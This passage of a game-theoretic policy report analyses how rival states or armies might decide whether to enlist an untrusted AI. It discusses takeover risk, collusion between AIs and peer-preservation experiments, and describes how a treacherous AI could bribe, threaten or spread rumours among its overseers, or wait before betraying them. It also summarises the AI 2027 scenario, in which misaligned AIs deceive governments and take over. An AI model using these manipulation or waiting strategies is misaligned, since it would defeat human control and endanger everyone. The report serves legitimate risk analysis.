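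When the stakes are equal and the dangers independent, a growing danger moves the rivals almost directly from a prisoner's dilemma to harmony, and how much they trust each other hardly matters. This is a problem for the claim that a shared danger produces an assurance game.

The stakes are often unequal, though. Suppose defeat would mean occupation, while victory would bring a favourable border and some reparations, so that L is 5 and W is still 1. The temptation threshold stays at 10%, but joining in is now better than holding out until p reaches about 43%. At 20%, holding out is worth −5.8 and joining in −4.52. Both staffs would be content to leave the AI alone, but either would enlist it on learning that the other had. Two countries that each fear conquest more than they desire it are good candidates for an assurance game, even if their AIs are unconnected.

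The reverse happens when losing matters little. If L is 0.5, joining in is worthwhile only up to 8.1%, while going first is worthwhile up to 10%. The game is chicken between those figures. Two companies competing for a contract that neither needs might be in this position, since each would use a risky AI if the other didn't, but wouldn't add a second one.

### Copies of one AI

If both armies would run copies of the same AI, the dangers they face are not independent, because either both copies are treacherous or neither is.

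Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI is treacherous. If it is, and both armies depend on it, it certainly takes over. If only one army depends on it, it may fail, because the other army's networks are free of it and that army's officers can still fight. Which game the armies are playing then depends on how likely a treacherous AI is to take over when only one of them depends on it.

| Chance that a treacherous AI succeeds from one army | p1 | p2 | Game |
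|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 5% | 30% | Chicken |
| 1 in 2 | 15% | 30% | Harmony |
| 5 in 6 | 25% | 30% | Assurance game |

A more capable AI can make restraint either more or less secure. When the AI is weak, a staff is tempted to enlist it first, but it would be reckless to enlist it after a rival has. A stronger AI is too dangerous to enlist alone, so neither staff is tempted to go first. Once the AI is strong enough to be almost as dangerous with one host as with two, a staff that holds out after its rival enlists gives up the war for very little extra safety, and joining in becomes the better choice. Two staffs whose restraint was secure last year might find that it now depends on trust, even though their aims haven't changed and the AI is no more likely to betray them.

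The middle of the table also shows the value of a faction that stays out. Its army could still fight the AI if needed, which helps protect both sides' people. The low value of p1 depends on this.

### Who commits first

At p1 = 5% and p2 = 30%, a side's payoff is 0.5 if it alone enlists the AI, −1.4 if only its rival does, and −2.7 if both do. Each staff would therefore like to enlist the AI early and visibly, and leave the other to hold back.

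In chicken, secrecy works against a faction that enlists the AI, because its rival may unknowingly do the same, leaving both with the outcome they most wanted to avoid. Clifton makes the general point that a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Closer monitoring can expose a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but it also makes such commitments more useful, and Clifton leaves open which effect is stronger. An inspection regime that reported every enlistment immediately would greatly help the two staffs in an assurance game, where each wants to know that the other is holding back. In chicken, it would also let each staff show the other that it had already enlisted the AI, which could pressure the other to hold back.

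To convince the enemy that it will not back down, a faction might hand its air defences over to the AI so completely that it could not take them back during the war. But giving up the off switch would make the AI harder to control. If this raised p1 from 5% to 12%, enlisting alone would be worth −0.2 and there would be no point in going first. Chicken over an untrusted AI is therefore most likely where a faction can commit itself politically, for instance by announcing an alliance it would be humiliating to cancel, and still keep technical control.

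Threats also work differently in the two games. In an assurance game, a staff that warns "if you enlist it, so will we" would follow through, but an enemy that expects restraint doesn't want to enlist anyway. In chicken, the enemy does want to enlist, and the warning is a bluff because the staff would do better not to enlist once the enemy had. The staff could make the threat credible by committing to enlist automatically if the enemy does. An enemy that believed this would compare −2.7 if both enlist with 0 if neither does, and leave the AI alone. But a false report could then set off two enlistments that neither side chose.

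If neither side manages to commit, each may have to guess what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each side enlists the AI with a probability of about 28%. Neither enlists it a little over half the time, and both do about one time in thirteen. Drawing lots for the right to enlist it would prevent both from doing so, but would give each side an average payoff of −0.45, so both would still do better to leave the AI alone. An agreement to leave it alone would need a penalty for violations, because a side that expects the other to comply gains by breaking the agreement.

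Making joint enlistment more dangerous can lower the chance of takeover if it moves the rivals from a prisoner's dilemma into chicken. When p1 is 5% and p2 is 15%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both enlist the AI and face a 15% chance of takeover. If p2 rises to 16%, they are in chicken, and if they settle on one of its two stable outcomes, only one enlists the AI and the chance of takeover falls to 5%. In Baliga and Sjöström's bargaining model, too, the probability of conflict does not consistently rise or fall with its cost. The reduction in takeover risk depends on both sides knowing who is supposed to give way, which is a lot to expect in a war between two proud and evenly matched states.

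### AIs that watch each other

A second AI might also make a takeover less likely. If the enemy's AI started to seize control, the staff's own AI could notice and resist, so p2 would be lower than p1. Enlisting an AI in response to the enemy would then both even the contest and make the staff safer. At p1 = 20% and p2 = 10%, it raises the staff's payoff from −2.6 to −0.9. This is still an assurance game, because neither side wants to enlist first, but if one did, the other would soon follow.

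*The Polarity Problem* gives some support to the idea that several AIs are safer than one. It argues that humans are less likely to lose power in a world with several superintelligences than in a world with one. It models conflicts between AIs using how long the attacker and defender each need to prepare and how far the defender lags behind. These quantities also matter for the two staffs, because an AI that one staff enlists in a panic, a month after the enemy, may arrive too late to check anything.

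The commentary on the AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs lists the advantages that aligned and misaligned AIs would each have. An aligned AI can prove its honesty more easily, because it has nothing to hide, and it can expect human help. A misaligned AI can use whatever forms of attack are easier than defence, and it can act without waiting for permission or obeying the law. Neither side's staff can count on the aligned AI's advantages, because each would be relying on an AI it suspects.

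Enlisting both AIs might still work if they had different goals and distrusted each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such AIs would ally against humans anyway. It is responding to the hope that AIs at odds with humanity are probably at odds with each other too, so their users might be able to make siding with humans the better option for each. Even if the AIs dislike each other, an agreement between them is worth having if each expects to lose more by fighting than by dividing what the humans have.

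Experiments on present systems give a little reason to worry. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested misbehaved in some way to protect another model, although no one had given it that goal. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that this might resemble "AI solidarity", and also offers the more ordinary explanation that the models reproduce a protective instinct learned from human writing. Protecting another model from shutdown is very different from dividing the world with it, but a staff that wants its AI to report on the enemy's AI would be relying on its willingness to expose another model.

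A staff can work out how sure it needs to be that the AIs won't collude. Suppose p1 is 20%, and p2 is 10% if the AIs check each other but 50% if they collude. Holding out is worth −2.6, so joining in is better if p2 is below about 29% overall, which requires the chance of collusion to be below about 47%. A staff facing defeat could easily persuade itself that the chance is lower than that, and its own AI would readily agree.

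### An AI with plans of its own

A treacherous AI would have some control over the two probabilities, which this report has so far treated like the odds of an accident. It could choose whom to help, what to tell them and when to turn on them. If it needed both armies in order to succeed, it would want both to enlist it and would have good reason to prevent the two staffs from agreeing to refuse.

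*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) studies how an outsider who would suffer from others' cooperation can break up a stag hunt by sabotaging communication between the players, paying bribes or imposing penalties. An untrusted AI could do all three. It could interfere with the line over which the two staffs reassure each other. It could bribe them by offering better terms to whoever signs first, which raises W. When p1 is 20% and D is 9, going first becomes the better choice once W exceeds 2.25, so the AI would have to more than double the prize. It could also threaten to give the enemy its best work if a staff refuses. That raises L, which doesn't tempt a staff that trusts its enemy but matters a lot to one that doesn't.

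In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4's message to foreign leaders has several of these elements. Agent-4 promises that they will be able to see everything it does and shut it down, which would lower their estimates of p1. It warns that countries without its help will soon fall behind those that accept it. It also tells leaders who seem open to temptation that it can serve their personal and political ends, which raises W for the person who decides. Later it secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, and governments respond to the crime by bringing it into their policing and cyberdefence.

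Spreading suspicion is easier than any of this, but whether it works depends on the game. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models two leaders who each choose a hawkish or a dovish act, and an extremist in leader A's country who can only make public statements. A leader who acts hawkishly loses an amount that differs from leader to leader, but gains μ if the other leader is dovish. A dovish leader who faces a hawkish one loses d. Each leader knows only their own loss from acting hawkishly, but the extremist also knows A's.

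If d is larger than μ, each leader is more inclined to be hawkish when the other is, as in an assurance game. The extremist then makes a provocative statement only when A is wavering. B hears it, infers that A is about to turn hawkish, and usually turns hawkish too, and A turns hawkish out of fear of B. Silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A is not one of the waverers, who would have been dovish without interference, and so becomes more suspicious. Leaders of every type, on both sides, would be better off without the extremist. If μ is larger than d, as in chicken, a hawkish extremist can achieve nothing this way, because whatever makes B more hawkish makes A back down.

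In an assurance game, an AI that wants both staffs to enlist it could therefore gain from a rumour, because the most persuasive thing it could tell either staff is that the enemy has already accepted. In chicken, the same rumour would lead a staff that believed it to turn the AI down.

The model is difficult to apply to an AI. People believe the extremist because he would prefer B to stay dovish, which sometimes gives him reason to keep quiet. An AI that openly wanted both sides to enlist it would make the provocative statement every time, so a careful listener would learn nothing from it. To manipulate careful listeners, the AI would have to hide what it wants or forge evidence.

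Real listeners may be less careful. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) had people play a game of this sort in a laboratory while a third party sent public messages. Hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely, and what the third party stood to gain had little effect on how people responded. Evdokimov and Garfagnini favour the explanation that the message acts as a focal point, something conspicuous that each player expects the other to act on. If so, an AI that neither staff trusted could still set them against each other, as long as each knew that the other had heard it. A mediator who wanted both to hold back could use the same effect.

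The leaders might try to agree to ignore the provocation, but Baliga and Sjöström explain why this is hard. Even a leader who plans to be hawkish wants the other to be dovish, so an appeal for calm is no evidence of good intentions. A leader who lets a provocation pass may also look weak at home and lose office.

A treacherous AI can also gain by waiting. Suppose a staff thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI is treacherous, and that a treacherous AI would sooner or later take over, so p1 is 20%. The staff then watches it do civilian work for a year without incident. If a treacherous AI would have had a 10% chance of revealing itself each month, the year without incident lowers p1 to about 7%, which is below the temptation threshold. If a treacherous AI would have waited for a war, the year is no evidence, and p1 is still 20%. The staff would see the same record in both cases, so it would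 have to know the AI's plans to interpret it.

Once both armies depend on the AI, it may be able to influence who wins. It could prolong the war by helping whichever side was behind, while both armies gave it more work to replace the soldiers they lost. Neither army would then win, rather than each having an even chance, and p2 would rise for as long as the fighting lasted.

### The bargain in *AI 2027*

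The race ending of *AI 2027* combines several of these dangers. By 2028 the United States relies on the AI Agent-5 and China on DeepCent-2. Both are misaligned, but in somewhat different ways, so they are not natural allies. They still agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries build up their forces under AI direction.

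In 2029 the two governments sign a peace agreement that the AIs proposed. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish but inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it. Its position improves with time, and people trust it more with every week that passes without treachery, so it waits until the middle of 2030 to kill nearly everyone.

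This is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely such a bargain is, but it shows how badly a staff could misjudge p2. In 2028 the two AIs would have looked like independent dangers, or even like a check on each other, since they came from hostile countries and had different goals. Each government could have defended its decision as a reply to the other's. The treaty that seemed to end the rivalry was a joint enlistment, because both sides handed their computers to the same untrusted AI.

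Baliga and Sjöström's model also does not cover the two AIs' behaviour. In the model, adding a second extremist on the other side does not necessarily make conflict more likely, because leader A learns something about leader B from what the second extremist says and when it stays silent. That result assumes that the extremists act separately, but the AIs in the story are working together.

The bargain is the weakest point in the story, because the AIs have as much reason to distrust each other as the humans do. The commentary in the AI Futures Project's later scenario notes that each misaligned AI would do best to cooperate while it was useful, then betray its partner as soon as it could seize power alone. At first they cooperate only because neither can yet seize power alone. Later they too rely on a jointly designed successor, but they are not entirely confident that it will honour their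 agreement, because they also find it hard to give an AI the goals they intend.

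## The argument that a shared danger does not deter

Suppose one of the two general staffs is certain that the enemy will accept the AI's help tonight. If the AI then takes over, both countries are lost even if this staff refused, so it may as well accept too and try to win. The same reasoning would apply if the disaster were ten times worse.

The finance scholar David Tan builds a model on this argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The model is about two states racing to deploy AGI, but the argument extends easily to enlisting an untrusted AI. If the argument is right, the danger of takeover does not deter rivals, however large it grows.

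### How the danger cancels

The game in the model ends as soon as one state deploys. That state, the leader, pays an investment I. With probability π its AGI is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π the AGI is misaligned and each state loses D. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

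The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, because holding back gives the follower no protection. A state that asks how much better it is to lead than to follow subtracts the second payoff from the first, and the loss cancels. Leading is better when V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Tan calls this the preemption threshold, and D has no effect on it.

A state can also ask whether deploying is worth the risk at all, which it is if the leader's payoff is above zero. This requires V to exceed the survival threshold,

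(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π),

which does rise with D. Between the two thresholds lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state expects to lose by deploying but to lose more if its rival deploys first.

In the example below, the investment is 1, the AGI is safe with probability 0.8, and the follower gets no share of the prize.

| | D = 20 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption threshold | 1.25 | 1.25 |
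| Survival threshold | 6.25 | 26.25 |
| Survival threshold minus preemption threshold | 5 | 25 |
| Payoff from leading, if the prize is 4 | −1.8 | −17.8 |
| Payoff from following, if the prize is 4 | −4 | −20 |
| Advantage of leading | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The states start to deploy at a prize of 1.25 however bad the catastrophe would be. A fivefold increase in D only widens the range of prizes for which they deploy at an expected loss. (The paper subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which would make the gap negative, but the gap does widen.)

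If anything, the formulas understate the pressure to go first. They assign a follower a payoff of 0 when the leader's AGI is safe, the same as if nobody had deployed, although the paper describes defeat as the loss of a state's sovereignty. If defeat were as bad as victory is good, the preemption threshold in the example would fall from 1.25 to 0.625.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The prospect of shared ruin seems to have restrained the nuclear superpowers, but Tan argues that a nuclear power could stay safe by waiting, while a state in the AGI race cannot. If each nuclear power can retaliate after a first strike, neither has reason to strike, and a side that does nothing keeps what it has. In the AGI race, if the rival's AGI works, the state that waited is dominated and cannot retaliate, and if the AGI fails, that state shares the ruin. Tan put the conclusion more bluntly in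 a January 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, writing that mutually assured destruction is now "merely a baseline condition".

The paper gives a separate formula for the nuclear case. If π is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's whole arsenal, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. This threshold rises with D, as deterrence requires. But it is the same as the survival threshold in the AGI race when the follower gets no share, so the same numbers would again give 6.25 and 26.25.

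Much of the contrast therefore arises because Tan compares striking with peace in the nuclear formula, but deploying with being beaten in the preemption threshold. A nuclear power convinced that enemy missiles were about to launch would also compare striking with being struck first, and might well fire. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined how two rational sides could reach that point, as each side's fear of what the other fears compounds the chance of an attack.

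Nuclear powers stay short of that point because each knows the other would lose by striking. The danger of takeover can deter in the same way, since whoever goes first risks a takeover even if no one retaliates. But it is a less dependable deterrent, because retaliation by a country with missile submarines is close to certain, while a takeover might be only 20% likely. A country can also make itself harder to attack by building more submarines, but no general staff would make an AI more treacherous to deter an enemy from using it.

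The claim that a beaten state could not retaliate is also disputed. Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents by finding submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and shooting down any missiles that are launched. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives two reasons to doubt this: states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack on the launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. If a beaten state could retaliate, victory would be worth less and defeat would be less complete, so rivals would have less reason to hurry.

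### When nobody goes first

Tan's payoffs fit the four-outcome tables used for the other games if we assume that, when both states try to deploy at once, each is equally likely to be first. Each state's expected payoff in that case is the average of the leader's and follower's payoffs.

| Outcome for one state | V = 4, D = 20 | V = 10, D = 20 | V = 10, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
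| It deploys alone | −1.8 | 3 | −13 |
| Both try to deploy | −2.9 | −0.5 | −16.5 |
| Its rival deploys alone | −4 | −4 | −20 |
| Game | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

The first and third columns are in the suicide region, and both are assurance games. The region lies above the preemption threshold, where a state does best to deploy if its rival deploys, and below the survival threshold, where it does best to hold back if its rival holds back. Those two conditions define the assurance game, so "suicide region" and "assurance game" describe the same cases.

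Increasing D from 20 to 100 brings a prize of 10 into the suicide region, which Tan counts as making matters worse. But it also turns a prisoner's dilemma, in which the states are bound to race, into a game where they could both hold back. Papenhausen and Tan agree that the danger cancels when a side compares going first with being second, but counts in full when it compares going first with nobody going. They disagree about whether "nobody goes" is still a possible outcome.

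Earlier economists who studied races of this kind did include joint delay as a possible outcome. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that two firms can both put off adopting a technology if adopting first gains them little enough. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, applied the idea to two firms that must each decide when to start research towards the same patent. If leading is ever worth more than joint delay, one firm starts early and the other follows later. If it never is, joint delay is also an equilibrium, and a better one for both firms. Even then, a firm may start early purely for fear that the other will, which Weeds calls "somewhat irrational".

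Joint delay should appeal to the states in Tan's model, because safety improves with research time. If the chance of a safe AGI is 80% now, doubling the research will raise it to 96%. With a prize of 4 and D at 20, deploying alone would then be worth 2.04 instead of −1.8. Two states that both wait therefore get a safer AGI. Tan argues that waiting has no value because a follower cannot escape the leader's mistakes, but this applies only to a state that waits alone.

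The cancellation also depends on a second AI adding no danger. That holds in Tan's game, which ends at the first deployment. With two separate AIs, as explained earlier, the added danger can discourage a staff from enlisting one even after its rival has. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

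### A truce that unravels

Rivals in an assurance game now may still race if both expect the temptation to grow. Tan's prize changes over time, but both thresholds come from the payoffs at a single moment, so they don't show what happens when the rivals look ahead.

Suppose the AI's offer to the two general staffs lasts three months, and the AI keeps improving, so the prize rises from 4 in the first month to 6 in the second and 8 in the third. Enlisting lowers a staff's payoff by 1, the AI stays loyal with probability 0.8, and D is 20. Both staffs know all this. The table starts with the last month because each earlier choice depends on what the staffs expect to happen later.

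| Month | Prize | Enlist alone | Both wait | Both enlist | Enemy enlists alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 8 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.3 | −4 |
| Second | 6 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −4 |
| First | 4 | −1.8 | −2.1 | −2.9 | −4 |

In the third month each staff does best to enlist the AI whether or not the other does, so both will, and each gets −1.3. If both wait in the second month, they can therefore expect only −1.3 each. A staff that enlists alone in the second month does better, with −0.2, so both enlist then and get −2.1 each. By the same reasoning both enlist in the first month and end up with −2.9 each, although neither would have gained by enlisting first if that had been the only month.

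This example supports Tan's pessimism about a race already under way, but not the claim that the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant. If D were 100, enlisting alone would be worth −14.6 even in the last month. Neither staff would expect to be tempted later, so restraint could hold for all three months. Restraint could also hold at D = 20 if the prize stopped growing at 6. A shared danger can therefore restrain rivals during a race if both expect the danger to stay above the temptation threshold.

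That condition is hard to meet. It fails if the AI becomes much more useful, and it can fail if the AI merely seems safer. Two states building AGI hope that research will reduce the danger, but if it does, each will again be tempted to go first, and fear of this could start the race early. The staffs facing an untrusted AI have a similar problem. Each month without an incident may lower their estimates of p1, and each staff knows that the other is watching the same record.

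### Before a race and during one

Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues to timing. In their model, two countries choose their pace before the race begins, and restraint can be stable if the shared harm is great enough. In Tan's account, the race is already under way when states decide whether to deploy, and the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

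If a rival is certain to go ahead, the shared danger cancels out in the RAND model too. With the numbers used earlier, a country facing an accelerating rival gains 2.4 by accelerating as well, however large the shared danger, so the best response is the same in both models. Tan assumes that the rival won't stop, which leaves open whether real rivals would.

Countries can also show restraint during a race. Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds, in which each country can respond to what the other did before. Both keep to the slower pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Ignoring the returns in each round, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any of them. A country that breaks this truce then gets a head start of only one round, worth 0.24 on average, but incurs the full shared cost whenever AGI arrives. The truce can hold if that cost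 is above 0.24, a tenth of what a single, simultaneous choice requires. So in this model the danger deters more effectively during the race than before it.

The truce depends on each country seeing the other accelerate and having time to respond. Tan's deployment is a single act that ends the game. The important difference is therefore whether a cheated side can still respond, and Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties also depends on this.

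### The threat of a breakout

Aschenbrenner argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so either could still have destroyed the other even if its rival had secretly rushed to build more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, since the first country to cheat could overpower the rest. He thinks an agreement to hold back from superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. If a lead of a few months is decisive, any party could break the agreement and win before the others catch up. He instead proposes that the democracies build a lead of about two years, use part of it to make the technology safe, and offer their rivals a deal once the outcome is clear.

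This argument is serious about detection and speed but less convincing about motive. The "huge edge" that Aschenbrenner expects a treaty-breaker to gain is worth having only if the treaty-breaker keeps control of the AI. He warns in the same chapter of extreme safety risks during rapid progress, but doesn't weigh them against that edge when he argues against treaties. Above the temptation threshold, a secret breakout would be a bad bet for the side that made it, even if nobody could answer it. The plan to win a long lead first also doesn't help two evenly matched armies.

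Breakout is easier still with an untrusted AI that already exists, because enlisting it is quicker and easier to hide than building one. The enemy might not find out until its own radar failed, so the threat of a matching response, which sustains the truce in the RAND model, would deter little. Restraint would depend almost entirely on each staff's own fear of the AI.

Some strategists hope to restore deterrence by stopping a breakout before it succeeds. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would detect and deter one another's attempts to build superintelligence. If it worked, "nobody deploys" would again be a realistic outcome. But the proposal is much better suited to stopping a long construction project than a decision to let an existing AI into a command network.

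Better monitoring may also fail near the end of a race. Tan expects it to calm the rivals while neither is close to deploying, since a state that can see its rival is years away has time to be careful. When the rival is nearly ready, the same information might frighten the trailing state into deploying an unsafe system. Under Tan's payoffs, though, the trailing state would do this only if it expected the rival to deploy. If inspectors could also show that the rival was ready but holding back, the trailing state would have reason to hold back too.

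### Would a smaller disaster slow the race?

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would restrain rivals, though many people expect it to. The paper's examples include a trading program that sets off a worldwide financial collapse and a system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid. Such an event might convince both states that D is larger than they had thought, but D doesn't affect the preemption threshold. Tan thinks a disaster would help only if it frightened governments into changing the payoffs, and that it could even speed up the race if each state trusted its own AI more than its rival's.

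But a disaster would also be evidence about how likely AI is to go wrong. If it lowered both staffs' estimate of the chance that the AI is loyal from 80% to 70%, the preemption threshold would rise only from 1.25 to 1.43. But enlisting alone in the last month of the three-month offer would be worth −1.4 instead of 1.4, so neither staff would expect the other to be tempted, and the truce need not unravel. Both staffs would have to draw the same lesson and know that the other had drawn it. They would be more likely to do so after a betrayal by the AI they had been offered than after a blackout caused by some other system.

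Tan also cites as evidence that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. That would be expected if the danger cancels out, but also if the people in charge thought it was small.

### Paying for the risk and sharing the prize

Tan thinks voluntary pauses would leave the incentives unchanged, and so proposes changing them. One remedy is a liability that falls only on the leader, so it does not cancel out as the shared danger does. A state would deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The liability would have to be 2D to make the leader take account of both sides' losses. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but argues that a smaller sum would still help.

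The other remedy is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example with D at 20, a share of about 44% would keep the states from deploying until the prize justified the risk to both. At D = 100 the share would have to be about 49%, and with an equal split neither state would gain by going first. Two armies at war have no regulator to hold a deposit, but they could try something like the second remedy by agreeing in advance to limit what the victor may demand. If each army believed that an enemy with a decisive advantage would keep the bargain, it would have less to gain by enlisting the AI and less to fear from refusing to.

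## Rivals who differ in strength, stakes or confidence

Any arrangement for restraint, including a promise to limit the victor's demands, holds only if the side more tempted to break it still keeps it. Two factions can both leave an untrusted AI alone in equilibrium only if each estimates the danger to be above its own temptation threshold. If one does not, it enlists the AI, and the other has to decide how to respond.

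### One cautious side and one tempted side

Suppose the chance of takeover is 20%, whether one army enlists the AI or both do. Both factions count victory as a gain of 1 and defeat as a loss of 1. Faction A counts a takeover as a loss of 9, so its threshold is 10%. Faction B, whose president thinks little about anything beyond the coming year, counts a takeover as a loss of only 1, so its threshold is 50%.

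| | B restrains | B enlists |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2.6, 0.6 |
| **A enlists** | −1, −1 | −1.8, −0.2 |

A's payoffs are those of an assurance game and B's are those of a prisoner's dilemma. B does better by enlisting the AI whatever A does. A would restrain if B did, but A can see that B won't, so A enlists too and gets −1.8 instead of the −2.6 it would get by restraining alone. Both enlisting is the only equilibrium. A could have held back safely against an opponent like itself, but its caution doesn't change the outcome against B.

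The result is the same if B shares A's values but thinks the danger is only 5%, because, as shown earlier, those stakes produce a prisoner's dilemma at that level of danger. The remedy differs, though. Evidence that raised B's estimate from 5% to 15% would bring it above B's threshold, but the same evidence would not move the short-sighted president, who would need to believe the danger exceeded 50%.

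A could also offer B a concession on the border in return for restraint. Mutual restraint would leave A 1.8 better off than the equilibrium does, while B gives up 0.6 by not going first. Both would gain if B values the concession at more than 0.6 and A loses less than 1.8 by making it. A would have to make the concession in stages, since B could otherwise accept it and enlist the AI anyway. Such concessions also reward a government for pretending to care less about a takeover than it does.

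If the armies have offers from two separate AIs, each with an independent 20% chance of taking over, A no longer follows B in enlisting one. Doing so would raise the total risk of takeover to 36% and lower A's payoff from −2.6 to −3.24. B therefore enlists its AI alone and probably wins the war.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

Differences in strength can divide two rivals in this way even if they agree about the danger and about how bad a takeover would be. The fullest treatment comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, who model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Their model has four main quantities:

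- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in such things as computing power and research.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. (The paper's letter for it is W. It is v below, since W already stands for the gain from beating a rival.)
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and it can be larger than 1.
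- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far a state can rely on being ahead.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and pausing brings none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of the researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The survey questions were rather different, so the 15% is a judgement. The model also assumes that this risk is the same for both states.

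If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability, because precautions take time. If both pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. "Pausing" in the formulas is therefore closer to careful development than to giving up the technology, and a state that is behind can expect to lose if it agrees to pause.

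Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Against a rival that pauses, a state does best to pause too if

C ≥ (v / 0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))R − 1.

Against a rival that races, it does best to pause if

C ≥ (0.85v / 0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)R − 1.

The first condition serves as the temptation threshold, and the second determines whether a state joins in. In both, the harm needed to deter a state rises with R, which explains why the laggard is harder to deter. Racing helps a state only where it would otherwise have lost. A strong frontrunner would have won most of the time anyway, so racing mainly adds a 15% risk to those victories. A laggard would usually have lost, so racing puts few victories at risk and could gain it many.

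The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1. The column headings are the paper's names for its four "worlds".

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption: both race | Subversion: only the laggard races | Trust: both pause or both race | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
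| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.2 and a cost of 2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause. Racing alone raises that chance to 38% and the laggard's expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21, even after allowing for catastrophe. The frontrunner then wins 88% of the time if it races too and 62% of the time if it keeps pausing. But its expected payoff is higher if it pauses (0.51) than if it races (0.45), because racing would make its own likely victory dangerous. So the frontrunner pauses, the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

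Only a frontrunner with a comfortable lead can do this. Subversion first appears at a lead of about 0.13, close to the 0.15 that a state gives up by pausing. With a lead of 0.1 and the same cost of 2, the frontrunner would still pause if the laggard did, but it would race if the laggard raced. Both race, as A and B did.

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the states are neck and neck, but in their formulas a small lead has mixed effects. It raises the cost C at which a mutual pause becomes possible, from 1.6 at exact parity to 2.8 with a lead of 0.1, because it makes the laggard more desperate without making the frontrunner secure. It also lowers the cost at which pausing stops depending on trust. Equal rivals need to trust each other until C reaches 8.9, while a frontrunner with a lead of 0.1 will pause unconditionally from 4.3, and the laggard then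 does best to pause as well.

Papenhausen's conservative figures, which make doom nine times as bad as winning is good, put C at 4 on this scale. At that value a mutual pause is possible in every row of the table, and with a lead of 0.2 it is the only equilibrium. These results depend on the 15% risk from racing. If racing carried a 5% risk and gained correspondingly less speed, equal states would need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 before a mutual pause became possible.

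More uncertainty also helps. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. In the formulas, one state always succeeds, and a higher σ only makes it more random which one does, so a burst of speed improves a state's chances less. The paper instead attributes the effect to neither state being sure that superintelligence is possible, which the formulas don't model.

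Reducing the winner's advantage also helps, and it is probably the easiest of these quantities to change by agreement. In the example where only the laggard raced, the laggard would pause if the loser could count on slightly more than a third of the value of victory.

The model builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which each team chooses any level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI, which works as intended with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

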